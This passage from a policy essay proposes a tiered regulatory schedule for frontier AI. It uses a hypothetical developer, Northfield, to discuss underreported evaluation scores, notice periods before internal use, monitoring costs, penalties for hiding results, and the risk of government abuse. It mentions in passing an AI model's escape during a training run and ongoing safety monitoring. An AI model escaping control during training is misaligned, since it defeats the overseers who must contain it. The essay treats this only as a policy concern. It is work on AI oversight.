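On March 8 Northfield publishes the weights, which is legal because its reported score is 23 percent. The true score is 38 percent, well above the 31 percent that was safe for release. In November better testers find the true score of 62 percent, and Northfield moves from level 2 to level 4 in a day. Northfield can still withdraw its hosted model but not the published one, which users may push past the danger level within two years.

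A corrected reading should take effect immediately. When a developer limits what testers can examine, the regulator could score the model at the top of the plausible range, as in Mehta's Model X example.

#### If a new model skips levels

Suppose the readings are accurate, but Northfield's next model scores 66 percent, up from 38 for the previous one. With only monthly tests, staff could use the new model for weeks before anyone measured it.

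*The Frontier Scenario*, ARI's fictional account of a developer called Unicorn AI, describes a way to avoid this. Unicorn has to notify the government 45 days before its staff start using a model. Federal testers then get 30 days to examine a version without its safeguards, and Unicorn may go ahead if they find nothing. In the story, the federal testers get much further on cyberattack tasks than Unicorn's own testers did. Unicorn has seven days to answer and cannot deploy the model while it fixes the problem.

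If Northfield's staff planned to start using the new model on April 12, 2027, the company would give notice by February 26 and the testers would report by March 28. The level 4 restrictions would then apply before anyone outside the training and testing teams had used the model. The older model could stay on the market at level 1.

Security is harder to fix in time, because the new weights are already on Northfield's servers and upgrades take weeks or months. The level 1 security plan therefore has to protect the strongest model that the next training run might produce. The evaluations in ARI's scenario also don't cover training, though the September escape at OpenAI happened during a training run. A schedule should limit network access during training regardless of how the last model scored.

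### Objections

Cost is the most obvious objection. At OpenAI's monitoring overhead of about 20 percent, a developer that spends $50 million a year on monitored computing would pay another $10 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for this, so large companies can evidently afford it. Withdrawals cost much more, since Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it had to recall. Anthropic also argued that if one narrow way around a model's safeguards justified a recall, nearly all new releases would stop. This is a good reason to let early levels tolerate some successful attacks and to save withdrawal for the last level.

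Fixed compliance costs also favor large companies. A $20 million compliance program would equal 20 percent of the training budget of a developer that spends $100 million on training, but only 0.2 percent for one that spends $10 billion. Mehta recommends free compliance software, grants for nonprofit developers, and requirements that grow with a developer's capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier rules to cover only five to ten US companies, which would spare most startups the cost, but not a startup about to enter that group. Limits on releasing weights would also remove free alternatives to the largest companies' products, and none of these remedies addresses that.

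Developers might hide their progress to avoid restrictions, or hurry to pass a threshold before the rules tighten. ARI would never penalize a developer for a truthful disclosure alone and would protect those that correct errors in good faith. But a truthful report could still cut Northfield off from its unapproved customers for two months, as the July result did. If hiding a result saves a developer $100 million and the regulator has a 25 percent chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed $400 million to deter this. Better detection would allow smaller penalties. In ARI's scenario, 10 to 12 federal examiners work inside the company and estimate for themselves how much of its research is automated. They would notice if an evaluation that used to take six weeks suddenly took two.

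A harder problem is that foreign rivals could gain ground while a company is restricted. Northfield could not start a larger training run for 98 days in 2027, long enough for a competitor three months behind to catch up. Mehta hopes that common standards in the US, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would discourage companies from moving to places with weaker rules, but leaves the question of developers that refuse to comply for later work. Axios reported in August that the frontier companies had signed a joint letter about pacing, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevented the behavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Losing ground to rivals is mainly a risk of training pauses and withdrawals. Better security and limits on releasing weights make it harder for rivals to copy a model, so a country can adopt those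 without waiting for an agreement.

A government could also abuse the schedule. Mehta warns that officials might use safety reports to spy on companies, demand hidden access to models, or punish developers that fall out of political favor. The US government already has some of this power without a schedule. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers that the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). OpenAI objected to making this the "long-term default." In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, cited two sources who said that the administration was choosing who could use new models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

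Published triggers and quick court rulings would make such decisions easier to challenge. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a clear and fair process set out in law. Mehta would restrict what officials may do with the data they collect, and ARI would end the system after nine years unless Congress renewed it. However, a schedule would give officials regular reports and perhaps staff inside each company, and a later government could misuse both. The list of approved users at level 3 is especially easy to abuse, because whoever controls it can favor friends and shut out critics. Developers should choose the users under published criteria, and the regulator should only check that they did so.
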